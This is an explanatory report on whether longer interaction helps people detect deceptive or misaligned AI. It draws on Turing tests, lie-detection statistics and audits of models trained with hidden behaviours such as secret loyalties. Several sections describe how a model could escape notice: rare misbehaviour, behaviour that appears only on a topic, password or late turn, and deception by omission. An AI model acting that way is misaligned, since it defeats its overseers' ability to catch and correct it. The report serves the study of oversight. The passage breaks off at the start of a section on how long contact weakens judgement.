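# Does longer interaction help people detect deceptive or misaligned AI?

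## What counts as longer interaction, and how detection is measured

People who oversee AI systems have to decide whether to trust them, either by talking to a system or by reading a record of what it did. They worry that the system is misleading them or working towards something nobody asked for. People often assume that more time makes this decision more reliable. Colleagues get to know each other over months and detectives question suspects for hours, so it seems natural that a deceptive system would eventually slip up.

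"Detect" and "longer" can each mean several things, and the obvious measure of detection, the percentage of correct verdicts, can change for reasons unrelated to skill. In this report, the *judge* is the person who must decide whether a system is human, honest or aligned, and a judge who also asks the questions is an *interrogator*. A *turn* is one message from the person and the reply to it. A *session* is one continuous period of interaction or review, ending in a verdict or a break. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text.

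### What a judge may be trying to detect

The oldest target is whether a conversation partner is a machine. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. This percentage is the machine's *win rate*. Chance is 50%, because each game has one human and one machine.

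Deception is a broader target. It means causing a false belief in someone in pursuit of an aim other than telling the truth, whether by lying, omission or pretence. A machine that passes for a person deceives about its identity but may be truthful about everything else. A false statement alone is not deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish deception from error and from hallucination, where a model invents facts with no aim behind them. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly does not treat uneven performance alone as deception, such as when a model handles a concept correctly in an exam but fails to apply it in an easier task.

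The remaining target is misalignment, where the system pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers or users did not intend. This may or may not involve deception.

Success at one of these does not carry over to another. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about a fictional crime. Both copies were suspects, and one had permission to lie. Every player knew from the start that both suspects were machines, but players found the liar in only 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), where guessing would give 50%. Players who found the liar learnt nothing about unintended aims, because the game's makers had told it to behave that way.

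A model can also be misaligned without lying. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion or a secret loyalty to a country. A self-promoting model could recommend itself repeatedly without saying anything false, and a judge who checked every fact would rate it as honest. A model with a secret loyalty might answer a hundred questions about cookery truthfully and well without revealing that loyalty.

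Scoring a judge also requires knowing the correct answer, which is less certain for lying than for whether a partner is a machine, and less certain still for misalignment. Researchers know whether the partner is a machine. To establish whether it is lying, they usually rely on having instructed it to lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a model told to play a liar may be acting a part without intending to make anyone believe anything. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The owner now has a false belief, but the dog may simply have learnt that whining opens doors. One test would be whether the dog changes tactics with a sceptical owner. For misalignment, researchers mostly plant the unwanted behaviour themselves, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, so that they know what an auditor ought to find. A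 planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

### What "longer" can mean

Longer interaction most simply means more time. Jones and Bergen followed their five-minute games, the length Turing had suggested, with a study in which every game lasted fifteen minutes.

Interaction length can also be measured in turns instead of time. The players at the Italian festival had no time limit but could ask each suspect at most four questions. A fast typist can fit many more turns into fifteen minutes than a slow one, and a judge who pauses to think takes more time without getting more evidence.

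Longer interaction can also mean more sessions, spread over days or weeks. Unlike one long sitting, this lets the judge compare what a partner says now with what it said in earlier sessions. It also gives the judge time to forget, or to grow fond of the partner.

For AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools, "length" often refers to the length of the task. The usual measure comes from the evaluation group METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's duration as the time a human expert needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the procedure, in which several software engineers, typically about four, make timed attempts at each task and METR combines the times of the successful attempts. The measure does not include the time the AI takes, so an agent may finish a "ten-hour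 task" in far less than ten hours, and its overseer may spend five minutes on the result.

Those five minutes are another kind of length, the time spent reading a record without being able to ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test to students who had not taken part in it. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, and the readers were right 48.6% of the time. Time spent reading is plainly not equivalent to time spent questioning, although the two groups came from different populations, so reading instead of asking may not explain the whole gap.

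All of these measure the length of an interaction. Its *depth* is what the judge does with the time, such as following up an evasive answer or checking a claim against a source the partner does not control. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people detect lies much better when they can do such things than when they can only watch how someone comes across. Fifteen minutes of small talk is no deeper than five. A study of human liars, *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, shows how far length and depth can diverge. Judges who relied on consistency between interviews were right about 65% of the time, while those who attended to evasive answers were right close to 90% of the time.

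### How to score a judge

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. It depends on both the judge and the *base rate*, the proportion of cases that are deceptive.

Suppose a judge calls 80% of honest systems and 40% of deceptive systems honest. The judge assesses two sets of 1,000 systems, one in which half are deceptive and one in which 5% are.

| | Half deceptive | 5% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
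| Honest systems called honest | 400 of 500 | 760 of 950 |
| Deceptive systems caught | 300 of 500 | 30 of 50 |
| Deceptive systems missed | 200 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 79% |

The judge is no better in the second column than in the first, missing two in five deceptive systems in both. Accuracy rises only because the second batch contains more honest systems, which the judge classifies correctly more often. Someone who called every system honest would score 95% on that batch and catch no deceptive ones. In the same 5% batch, 190 of the 220 systems the judge accuses are honest. This is why *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that researchers report accuracy for lies and truths separately and state the proportions of each.

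The judge in the example leans towards "honest", as most people do. *Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies of people judging other people. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* gives their average accuracy as 54% overall, 61% for truths and 47% for lies, with about 57% of all statements judged true. These figures may overstate how well people usually detect lies, since an experimenter had asked the judges to look for them. Levine holds that without such a prompt, people often don't think of the possibility of deception, and then catch almost no lies. For example, when psychologists plant an assistant among their experimental subjects, the real subjects hardly ever suspect it.

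What one wants is a measure of how well a judge separates the two kinds of case, apart from any general lean. That measure is *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, set out the calculation for lie detection. Let H be the share of deceptive cases the judge calls deceptive, and F the share of honest cases the judge wrongly calls deceptive. Then

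d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1). Zero means no separation, and a negative score means the judge tends to get the two kinds the wrong way round. Our judge has H = 60% and F = 20%, which gives 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1, whatever the base rate. A companion score for the lean, C, is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] and comes to about 0.3. A positive value marks a truth bias, as *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* has it; Wright and colleagues print the signs the other way round, which does not fit their own formula.

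In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into small online teams and afterwards asked the human members what each teammate had been. The subtraction matters here because the members labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also gave that label to 27.6% of the humans. The resulting d′ is 0.117, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

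A study of interaction time must distinguish sensitivity from lean, because a longer session could make our judge more suspicious but no better at telling deceptive systems from honest ones. If d′ stayed at 1.1 and the lean disappeared, the judge would catch 71% of deceptive systems instead of 60%, but would also wrongly accuse 29% of honest ones instead of 20%. Anyone who counted only the deceptive systems caught would conclude that the extra time had worked. Levine reports that suspicion has the same effect when people judge human lies, raising accuracy on lies and lowering it on truths by roughly the same amount.

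Games with one partner of each kind avoid part of the problem. In a three-party Turing test, the interrogator must pick which partner is human, so a general tendency to assume partners are human cannot change the score. The festival game similarly has exactly one liar in every pair.

### Why chosen length misleads

Suppose a judge talks to twenty systems. Ten give themselves away in the first minute, so the judge stops there and gets all ten right. The other ten give nothing away, so the judge questions each for ten minutes, then guesses and gets five right. Accuracy is 100% in the short conversations and 50% in the long ones because the harder cases took longer. Cutting the long conversations to a minute would not have corrected any of the wrong verdicts.

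This problem arises with *chosen length*, where the judge decides when to stop, as opposed to *assigned length*, where the experimenter decides. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) tested the same 48 people under both conditions on one task, judging which of two flickering clouds of dots held more dots on average. In some blocks people answered when they felt ready. In others they could answer only after the dots vanished, at a time the computer picked. When people chose their own time, wrong answers took longer than right ones. When the computer chose, wrong answers were quicker, as one would expect if more looking brings more evidence. A researcher relying on the relation between time and accuracy would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the two conditions.

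The pattern seen with dots viewed for two seconds also appears in conversations, though the tasks are very different. Contrary to their expectation, Rathi and colleagues found that readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. They suggest that the original interrogators, who could stop early, may have done so once they were sure, which would leave the revealing exchanges in the short transcripts. Interrogators could also end Jones and Bergen's five-minute games early, and their accuracy was lower in longer games against ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. This is more likely because people who saw through ELIZA stopped early than because it became more convincing over time.

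The distortion can also run the other way. If bored players give up early and keen ones carry on, long conversations will seem more helpful than they are. Finding similar accuracy in short and long conversations doesn't settle the question either. At the festival, players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall figure, and Candussio and colleagues suggest that additional questions do not systematically improve detection. They may be right, but the players chose when to stop, so the data could have hidden a real benefit from extra questions if players used them on harder cases.

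Only studies that assign the length of interaction test the question directly, ideally by randomly assigning judges to short or long sessions with the same systems. Even with a fixed duration, as in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, players can choose how many messages to send. Judges can also make up their minds well before a session ends, even if they must stay for all of it.

There are four main views on whether longer interaction helps people detect deceptive or misaligned AI. The first is that it helps, because a false story or a hidden aim gets harder to keep up as the evidence grows. The second is that it adds little, because judges form a view early or look for the wrong signs however long they have. The third is that it weakens judgement, because familiarity and fatigue make judges less vigilant. The fourth is that how judges use the time matters more than how much they have,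 so a short session with pointed questions and outside evidence can reveal more than a long one without them.

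## The case that longer interaction exposes deception

People who want longer tests think a machine can pass a short conversation by making a good first impression. In a longer conversation, they argue, each reply gives the judge more evidence, a false story has to stay consistent with more earlier statements, and rare behaviour has more chances to appear. Much of this can be modelled with simple mathematics, which supports the argument under some conditions and undercuts it under others.

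### Who has asked for long tests

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet, and $20,000 will go to the winner's chosen charity. Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* and listed the test's length among the details Turing had left open. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each candidate, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human and its median rank for humanness is at least as high as that of two of the three people. All four candidates may invent their life histories.

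The rules don't explain the choice of two hours, but Kapor and Kurzweil both described what a judge could do with the time. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, expected "a smart judge bent on exposing it" to range over art, science, relationships and physical sensations until the machine ran out of material, since much of human experience never gets written down. Kurzweil, who argued the other side, agreed that the machine faced a special difficulty, because it would need a fictional past and most people cannot make up a life story that is convincing and stays coherent. He expected machines to manage it anyway.

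The bet appears to be still open as of December 2026, with no reported winner and a final test due in 2029. Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and predicted a long period of dubious claims. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games does not settle the bet. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) put the question to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who have given an AI an 85% chance of passing before the deadline.

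Even with two-hour interviews, the result of each trial would depend heavily on chance, because only three judges give a verdict on the computer. If each judge had a 70% chance of spotting it, independently of the others, at least two of the three would still miss it in about 22% of trials.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that today's language models need longer tests because a two-minute chat, with four or five messages from each side, cannot expose failures of long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. A model passed their simple test, in which people had two minutes with a single partner, and failed their enhanced test, which lasted five minutes. This doesn't show that the extra time made the difference, because the enhanced test also let people compare a human and a machine side by side, screened out inattentive participants with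 a quiz and paid a bonus for correct answers. Any of these changes could have helped. Rahimov and colleagues also cite a test in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but those judges chose how long to talk.

### Keeping a false story straight

Kurzweil's remark about fictional histories suggests the most intuitive reason why time might help. A liar has to make each new statement fit everything said before, while an honest speaker can rely on what happened. Ten statements form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 100 statements form 4,950, so doubling the length of a conversation would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one would be about 4% after ten statements and 99% after 100.

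This assumes that the judge notices when a late statement contradicts an early one, which a person may well have forgotten. A language model normally receives the whole conversation again each time it replies, up to some maximum length, so it may keep track of what it has said better than the judge does.

Honest people also contradict themselves, so contradictions are weaker evidence of deception than they seem. In the study of repeated interviews, evasive answers were a much better guide than consistency. A system that misleads by leaving things out also has few false claims to keep consistent.

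### How small clues add up

Longer conversations could help people detect deception even if the AI never contradicts itself. Suppose each reply contains a faint clue, such as an oddly tidy sentence, that points the right way slightly more often than the wrong way. A judge who adds up these clues will improve with every turn if the turns are independent, meaning that a misleading clue in one turn doesn't make a misleading clue in the next more likely.

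Over n turns, the average difference between the two kinds of partner adds up to n times its size in one turn. The random variation partly cancels out, so it grows only with the square root of n. Sensitivity is the difference divided by the variation, which gives

d′ after n turns = d′ per turn × √n

In a test where the judge must choose between a human and a machine, the judge compares two such totals, each with its own random variation. The chance of choosing correctly is

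accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion, the reverse of z. With a d′ of 0.2 per turn, the judge is right about 56% of the time after one turn with each candidate, which is barely better than guessing. After 100 turns with each, the judge is right about 92% of the time.

These numbers support the bettors' choice of two-hour interviews. Rahimov and colleagues point out that a typical conversation in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had only about eight messages, or four turns. After four turns, our imaginary judge would be right about 61% of the time. Two hours at the same pace would allow about a hundred turns. A judge who looked almost useless in the short test could therefore be quite reliable in the long one with no more skill.

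A d′ of 0.2 per turn may be too high. The people in Yan and colleagues' online teams scored lower than that over their whole interaction, although nobody had told them to look for AI. Under the square-root rule, a judge whose d′ per turn is half as large needs four times as many turns to reach the same accuracy.

### When turns are not independent

The main objection is that turns from one conversation share causes. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven automatic detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors labelled an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to predictable wording, which the detectors treated as a sign of a machine. Another essay by the same writer would probably have had equally predictable wording, so the detectors would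 have made the same mistake again. A human judge has the same trouble with a real person who writes stiffly, because a tenth stiff reply adds little evidence to the first nine.

Let r be the correlation between the random variation in any two turns with the same partner, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that every turn repeats the first. The formula becomes

d′ after n turns = d′ per turn × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

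As n grows, n / (1 + (n − 1)r) approaches 1/r. If r is 0.1, even an endless conversation provides no more evidence than ten independent turns. The table shows how accurately a judge chooses between two candidates, again with a d′ of 0.2 per turn.

| Turns with each candidate | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 9 | 66% | 66% | 62% |
| 25 | 76% | 74% | 65% |
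| 100 | 92% | 84% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 92% | 67% |

Even a small correlation between turns greatly reduces the benefit of a longer conversation. At r = 0.1, going from four turns to a hundred raises accuracy from about 60% to 67%, compared with 61% to 92% if the turns were independent. Nearly all of the benefit comes early, so extrapolating from the first ten turns would overestimate later accuracy.

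These values of r are only illustrative. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every pair of turns is equally correlated, however far apart they are. That is reasonable for a persona or writing style that lasts the whole conversation. If only neighbouring turns are correlated, perhaps because they concern the same topic, evidence builds up more slowly but has no ceiling. Changing the subject should therefore help, and splitting the time into separate sessions may help for the same reason.

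### Theorems about telling AI text from human text

Computer scientists have had a similar argument about whether software can tell AI-written text from human writing. Their theorems set limits on the best possible detector, so those limits also apply to a human judge with the same evidence.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, use a measure called *total variation*, or TV, of how much two sources of text differ. For every possible text, take the probability that the AI would produce it and the probability that a human would, and find the gap between them. Half the sum of all these gaps is the total variation. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. They prove that every detector obeys

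AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a more machine-like score than a random human text. It therefore corresponds to a judge's accuracy in picking the AI from two candidates. AUROC cannot exceed 0.68 when the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, and exceeding 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Plagiarism accusations need a stricter standard because false alarms are harmful. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

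This theorem holds for any two sources and any detector. The pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV falls as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data and in the GPT-2 family, where estimated TV fell as the models got larger. To estimate TV for GPT-2, they had to sort the model's whole vocabulary into five groups, and they acknowledge that estimating TV for real text is extremely hard.

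Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to work with. For example, someone checking whether a bot runs a Twitter account can collect many of its posts. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the posts are independent and all come from the same source, and that the detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each post. Under those assumptions, the total variation distance (TV) between a set of n AI posts and a set of n human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, however similar the two sources are, as long as they are not identical.

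In their theorem, the number of posts needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single post. Halving the difference between the sources therefore quadruples the number of posts, just as halving d′ does under the square-root rule. This is right for a faint difference spread over many posts, but it overestimates the number needed when the difference is rare and unmistakable. If 1% of an AI's posts contained something that no human would write, a detector would need a few hundred posts to be fairly sure of finding one, whereas the 1/δ² rule implies tens of thousands.

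Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. As passages got longer, the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90%. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. The square-root rule predicts only about 81%, so the classifier probably also used its evidence better.

The turns in a conversation depend on each other, and another theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues allows for some dependence. It assumes that the text divides into blocks, such as topics, that are independent of each other even if the sentences within each block are not. If one persona runs through a whole conversation, the conversation is more like a single block. Each extra turn then raises the number of turns the theorem requires, so the theorem no longer guarantees that some length will be enough.

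Schnell explains why the two sets of results are compatible. An ideal detector can never do worse with a longer text that contains the shorter one, because it could ignore the addition. But its errors won't necessarily fall to zero, since that depends on how the sources differ as the text continues. Unlike a reader, an interrogator can also choose each question based on the last answer, and so draw out differences that a finished text might not contain.

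The guarantee that more evidence never hurts applies only to a judge who weighs all of it correctly. A person can forget earlier answers or give too much weight to a charming one, and so judge less accurately after an hour than after five minutes.

### Waiting for rare misbehaviour

The square-root rule describes a partner who gives a little away in every reply. Many people who oversee AI are more concerned about a system that behaves perfectly well nearly all the time. Suppose it misbehaves on a fraction p of turns, with each turn independent of the others. The chance that it does so at least once in n turns is

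1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A strong argument for longer interaction is that a judge cannot recognise misbehaviour that has not happened yet. If p, the chance of misbehaviour in each turn, is 1%, there is a 90% chance that none occurs in the first ten turns. The chance of at least one instance is 18% after 20 turns and 63% after 100, and it reaches 95% only after 299. If the judge recognises only half of the instances, the rate of recognised instances falls to 0.5%, and a 95% chance of recognising at least one takes about 598 turns. As a rough rule, a 95% chance takes 3/p turns, so misbehaviour that happens once in a thousand turns takes about 3,000.

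But false alarms build up in the same way. A judge who wrongly objects to 1% of innocent replies has a 95% chance of objecting at least once over 299 turns with a perfectly honest system. If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance is still 26%. Long observation is therefore much more useful if the judge can check a suspicious reply before reaching a verdict.

A clean record also provides limited reassurance. A system that misbehaves on 0.5% of turns would have a 22% chance of completing 299 turns without an incident. If it then handled a million turns a day, it would misbehave on about 5,000 of them.

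All of these figures assume that misbehaviour is equally likely on every turn. But some hidden behaviour depends on a trigger, such as a particular subject, date or password. If the judge never supplies the trigger, p is zero on every turn, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is zero however many turns there are. An average rate can therefore be misleading. For example, a model might misbehave on 1% of turns across all its users because 1% of those turns mention a certain company, but a judge who never mentions the company would see none of it.

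Extra time can still help if the judge uses it to cover more subjects and the trigger is something people naturally bring up. But if only 30% of judges would ever raise the right subject, the detection rate can't exceed 30%, however long the sessions are. A password is even harder to find, because eight random letters allow about 209 billion combinations and a judge trying one per turn has almost no chance of hitting the right one.

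Sometimes the length of a conversation triggers misbehavior. If a system starts to misbehave only after fifty turns, a judge who always stops at twenty will never see it, no matter how many systems they test or how good their questions are.

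## The case that extra time adds little

Longer interaction helps people detect deception only if the interaction contains evidence of it. Psychologists have spent decades looking for signs that people are lying and have found only a few, most of them weak. If the signs of deception in AI are equally few and weak, an overseer who watches for an hour may learn little more than one who watches for a minute.

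### How well people spot lies

The meta-analysis *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 judges assessed truths and lies told by 4,435 strangers. The judges had no training or equipment and had to decide on the spot. On average, they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Their average d′ was 0.24, about a fifth of the 1.1 that the imaginary judge of 1,000 systems achieved.

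Average accuracy varied little between studies. Bond and DePaulo estimate its standard deviation at 4.5 percentage points, after allowing for chance variation between small samples. Police officers, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for video with sound. Judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and about as well as those who heard the speaker. The little useful information that judges had therefore seems to have come mainly from words.

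None of this directly shows that more time wouldn't help, because the typical statement lasted only 52 seconds and length was not among the six factors whose effects Bond and DePaulo estimated. Whether more time would help depends on why judges do so badly.

### Wrong cues or faint cues

Extra time may add little because judges look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avert their gaze. A judge who believes this will just count more averted glances in a longer session. The rival explanation is that the right signs are too faint for anyone to use well.

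Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations. To see which signs accompany lying, they used a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues. Most of the cues had little or no connection with lying. Hartwig and Bond expressed the results as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Lying had a correlation of 0.00 with eye contact and −0.20 with the amount of detail in a story, meaning that liars gave less detail. Across 57 cues, the average correlation, ignoring direction, was 0.09. If half of all statements are lies and the cue follows a bell curve, a judge who made perfect use of one cue of average strength would be right about 54% of the time.

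Even these figures may be too high. Simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that small studies and the tendency to publish only striking results may have made many cues to deception look much stronger than they are.

Hartwig and Bond then split judges' accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

The first part is how well a statistical formula can predict from a speaker's behaviour whether the speaker is lying. The next is how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts, which will be low if judges are inconsistent. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it will be low if judges rely on the wrong cues. With accuracy also written as a correlation, the result was

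0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 counts against the wrong-cues explanation. People may talk about gaze, but their verdicts depended more on whether the speaker seemed competent and the story plausible. The main limit was the correlation of 0.36. The equivalent correlation averaged 0.80 in 249 studies of other kinds of human judgement. Under the same assumptions as before, even a perfect judge could get only about 65% of verdicts right with a correlation of 0.36.

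Hartwig and Bond had to calculate the match indirectly, by dividing the accuracy by the other two parts, so any errors in those figures affect it too. Under a different assumption about how the formulas' errors are related, they put the match between 0.73 and 0.86. They also looked at 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both the cues that went with lying and the cues that swayed judges. The correlation between the two averaged 0.72 but ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Faint cues are therefore the better general explanation, though judges in some settings look for the wrong cues.

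The formulas for predicting lies used from 2 to 38 behavioural cues, and those with more cues were no more accurate. This comparison is between different studies, but it suggests that many of the extra cues were uninformative or redundant.

### Why faint cues may not add up

Faint cues don't by themselves make extra time useless. Under the square-root rule, even a very small d′ grows large over enough independent observations. Suppose a judge hears 25 statements from one speaker, who is either honest in all of them or lying in all of them, and each statement provides a d′ of 0.24. If the judge has no lean towards either answer, accuracy depends on the correlation r between the random variation in any two statements:

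| Statements heard | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 25 | 73% | 63% | 57% |

The argument that extra time adds little depends partly on judges making the same mistakes from one statement to the next. They probably do when judging people. Hartwig and Bond report that judges tend to believe speakers with baby faces, and a speaker's face doesn't change over an hour.

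A judge who knows how a speaker normally comes across could allow for this. In the experiments Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges with some earlier exposure to the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those with none. This is evidence that more contact can help, but the gain is under four points. A judge would also need some idea of how the speaker behaves when honest, which is hard to get from an AI system that may have been deceptive from the start.

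### Thin slices

Separate research on *thin slices*, psychologists' term for brief samples of someone's behaviour, compares short and longer observations more directly. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 38 results from studies in which people rated a stranger after seeing or hearing no more than five minutes of the stranger's behaviour. Researchers compared these ratings with an outside fact, such as whether the person was lying, how supervisors rated a therapist or how students rated a teacher.

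The average correlation between the ratings and the facts was 0.39, and for the 16 results about deception it was 0.31. As the table shows, accuracy did not rise steadily with the length of the slice. The number of results is in brackets.

| Time observed | All outcomes | Deception only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 0.33 (7) | 0.27 (2) |
| 30–60 seconds | 0.44 (7) | 0.36 (2) |
| 1–2 minutes | 0.39 (16) | 0.30 (7) |
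| 2–3 minutes | 0.24 (1) | 0.24 (1) |
| 3–4 minutes | 0.39 (3) | 0.39 (3) |
| 4–5 minutes | 0.45 (4) | 0.26 (1) |

Ambady and Rosenthal found that judgments based on less than half a minute of observed behavior did not differ significantly in accuracy from those based on longer observation. They suggest that the additional information may be redundant or even distracting.

These correlations look much better than 54% accuracy, partly because they describe groups of judges. The typical study had 37, and combining their ratings cancels out many individual mistakes, so an overseer working alone would do worse.

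The comparison between lengths is also weak. Most rows in the deception column contain only one, two or three results, so a real benefit from longer observation could easily have gone unnoticed. The short and long slices also came from different studies, with different speakers and questions. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* avoids that problem by taking excerpts from the same five-minute recordings. Across five studies of six nonverbal behaviours, one-minute excerpts predicted other facts about people somewhat less well than the full recordings did. For five of the six behaviours, two-minute excerpts did nearly as well as the full recordings.

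Thin-slice research therefore suggests that the third, fourth and fifth minutes of watching someone add little. It can't show what happens over hours or weeks, because Ambady and Rosenthal excluded observations longer than five minutes, a limit they call rather arbitrary. They also expected brief observation to work best for qualities that show in a person's manner, such as warmth or anxiety, and less well for conscientiousness and intelligence. An AI system's hidden aim is probably more like conscientiousness, since it may show only in how the system acts when it faces a particular choice.

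### Relying on one good cue

More recent work suggests that judges can improve without extra time. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, recorded interviews and live interviews. People who could use any cue performed at chance, while those who had to rely only on how detailed the story was could consistently tell lies from truths. Detail meant information such as who was involved, where and when (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

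Two of the studies compared this rule with a short list of cues. In one, some judges assessed transcripts on detail alone, while others also considered emotion, unexpected complications and whether the speaker admitted to forgetting things. According to *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, the judges with one cue were right 58.9% of the time and those with four cues 54.3%, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. In the other study, judges with one cue also had an explicit rule for turning it into a verdict. They were right 66.4% of the time, against 59.1% for judges with several cues, and the statistical evidence for the difference was stronger.

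Hartwig and Bond had found that people already treat a lack of detail as suspicious, so the wrong-cues explanation probably doesn't account for the improvement. Consistency is a likelier reason. Judges who weigh several impressions at once may weigh them differently each time, which would lower the second part of Hartwig and Bond's equation. A simple rule prevents this, and it also gives judges a reason to ignore most of what a longer conversation would add.

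Even with 66% accuracy, an overseer would be wrong about a third of the time when half the cases are deceptive. That accuracy is also close to the 65% that a perfect judge could reach according to Hartwig and Bond's figures, although the two estimates come from different sets of statements.

### Do these findings apply to AI?

All of this evidence concerns people lying to other people. A common objection is that laboratory lies have low stakes, so the liars have little reason to be nervous. Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence on this. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, lies were slightly easier to distinguish from truths when that motivation was stronger. Comparisons between studies did not show this difference, and motivated speakers tended to seem less honest whether or not they were lying. The objection matters less for AI because it depends on fear showing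 in a liar's face or voice, which people can't see or hear in a typed reply.

A more serious problem is that most of these studies showed judges video of people. Transcripts worked about as well as video with sound, so not seeing the speaker may not matter much. But the research on thin slices mostly concerns manner, and people may be able to judge manner faster than content. Ambady and Rosenthal found that including speech made no clear difference in clips under five minutes, and they suggest that words may become more informative when people observe for longer. The evidence that extra time adds little is therefore weakest for words, which are all an overseer gets from a text conversation.

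The level-of-detail rule may not work on a language model either. A person who invents a story has to think up names, places and times, but a model can produce plausible details as easily for a false story as for a true one, so a detailed answer may be weak evidence of honesty. A model that deceives by leaving something out could also be accurate and detailed about everything else.

On the other hand, a language model may have more regular verbal habits than people do as a group. Cues to human lying are averages over many speakers, and a phrase that suggests one person is lying may be normal for someone else who is being honest. Copies of one model are much more alike. If a model phrases its lies in a particular way, people could use the same cue to detect them in thousands of conversations, and even a short reply might be enough. At the Italian science festival, the lying copies of GPT-4.1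 did show verbal cues, although players made little use of them.

A model's verbal habit helps an overseer detect deception only if it distinguishes the model's lies from its honest answers. Many phrases that make text sound machine-written appear in both. To find a useful habit, the overseer needs examples of lies and honest answers, and an independent way to know which is which. A long conversation doesn't provide such examples if it never reveals the truth.

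## The case that longer contact weakens judgement

An overseer who spends an hour with a system may be a worse judge of it at the end than at the start. Research on people suggests two reasons: judges come to trust those they spend time with, and their attention fades when they watch for long.

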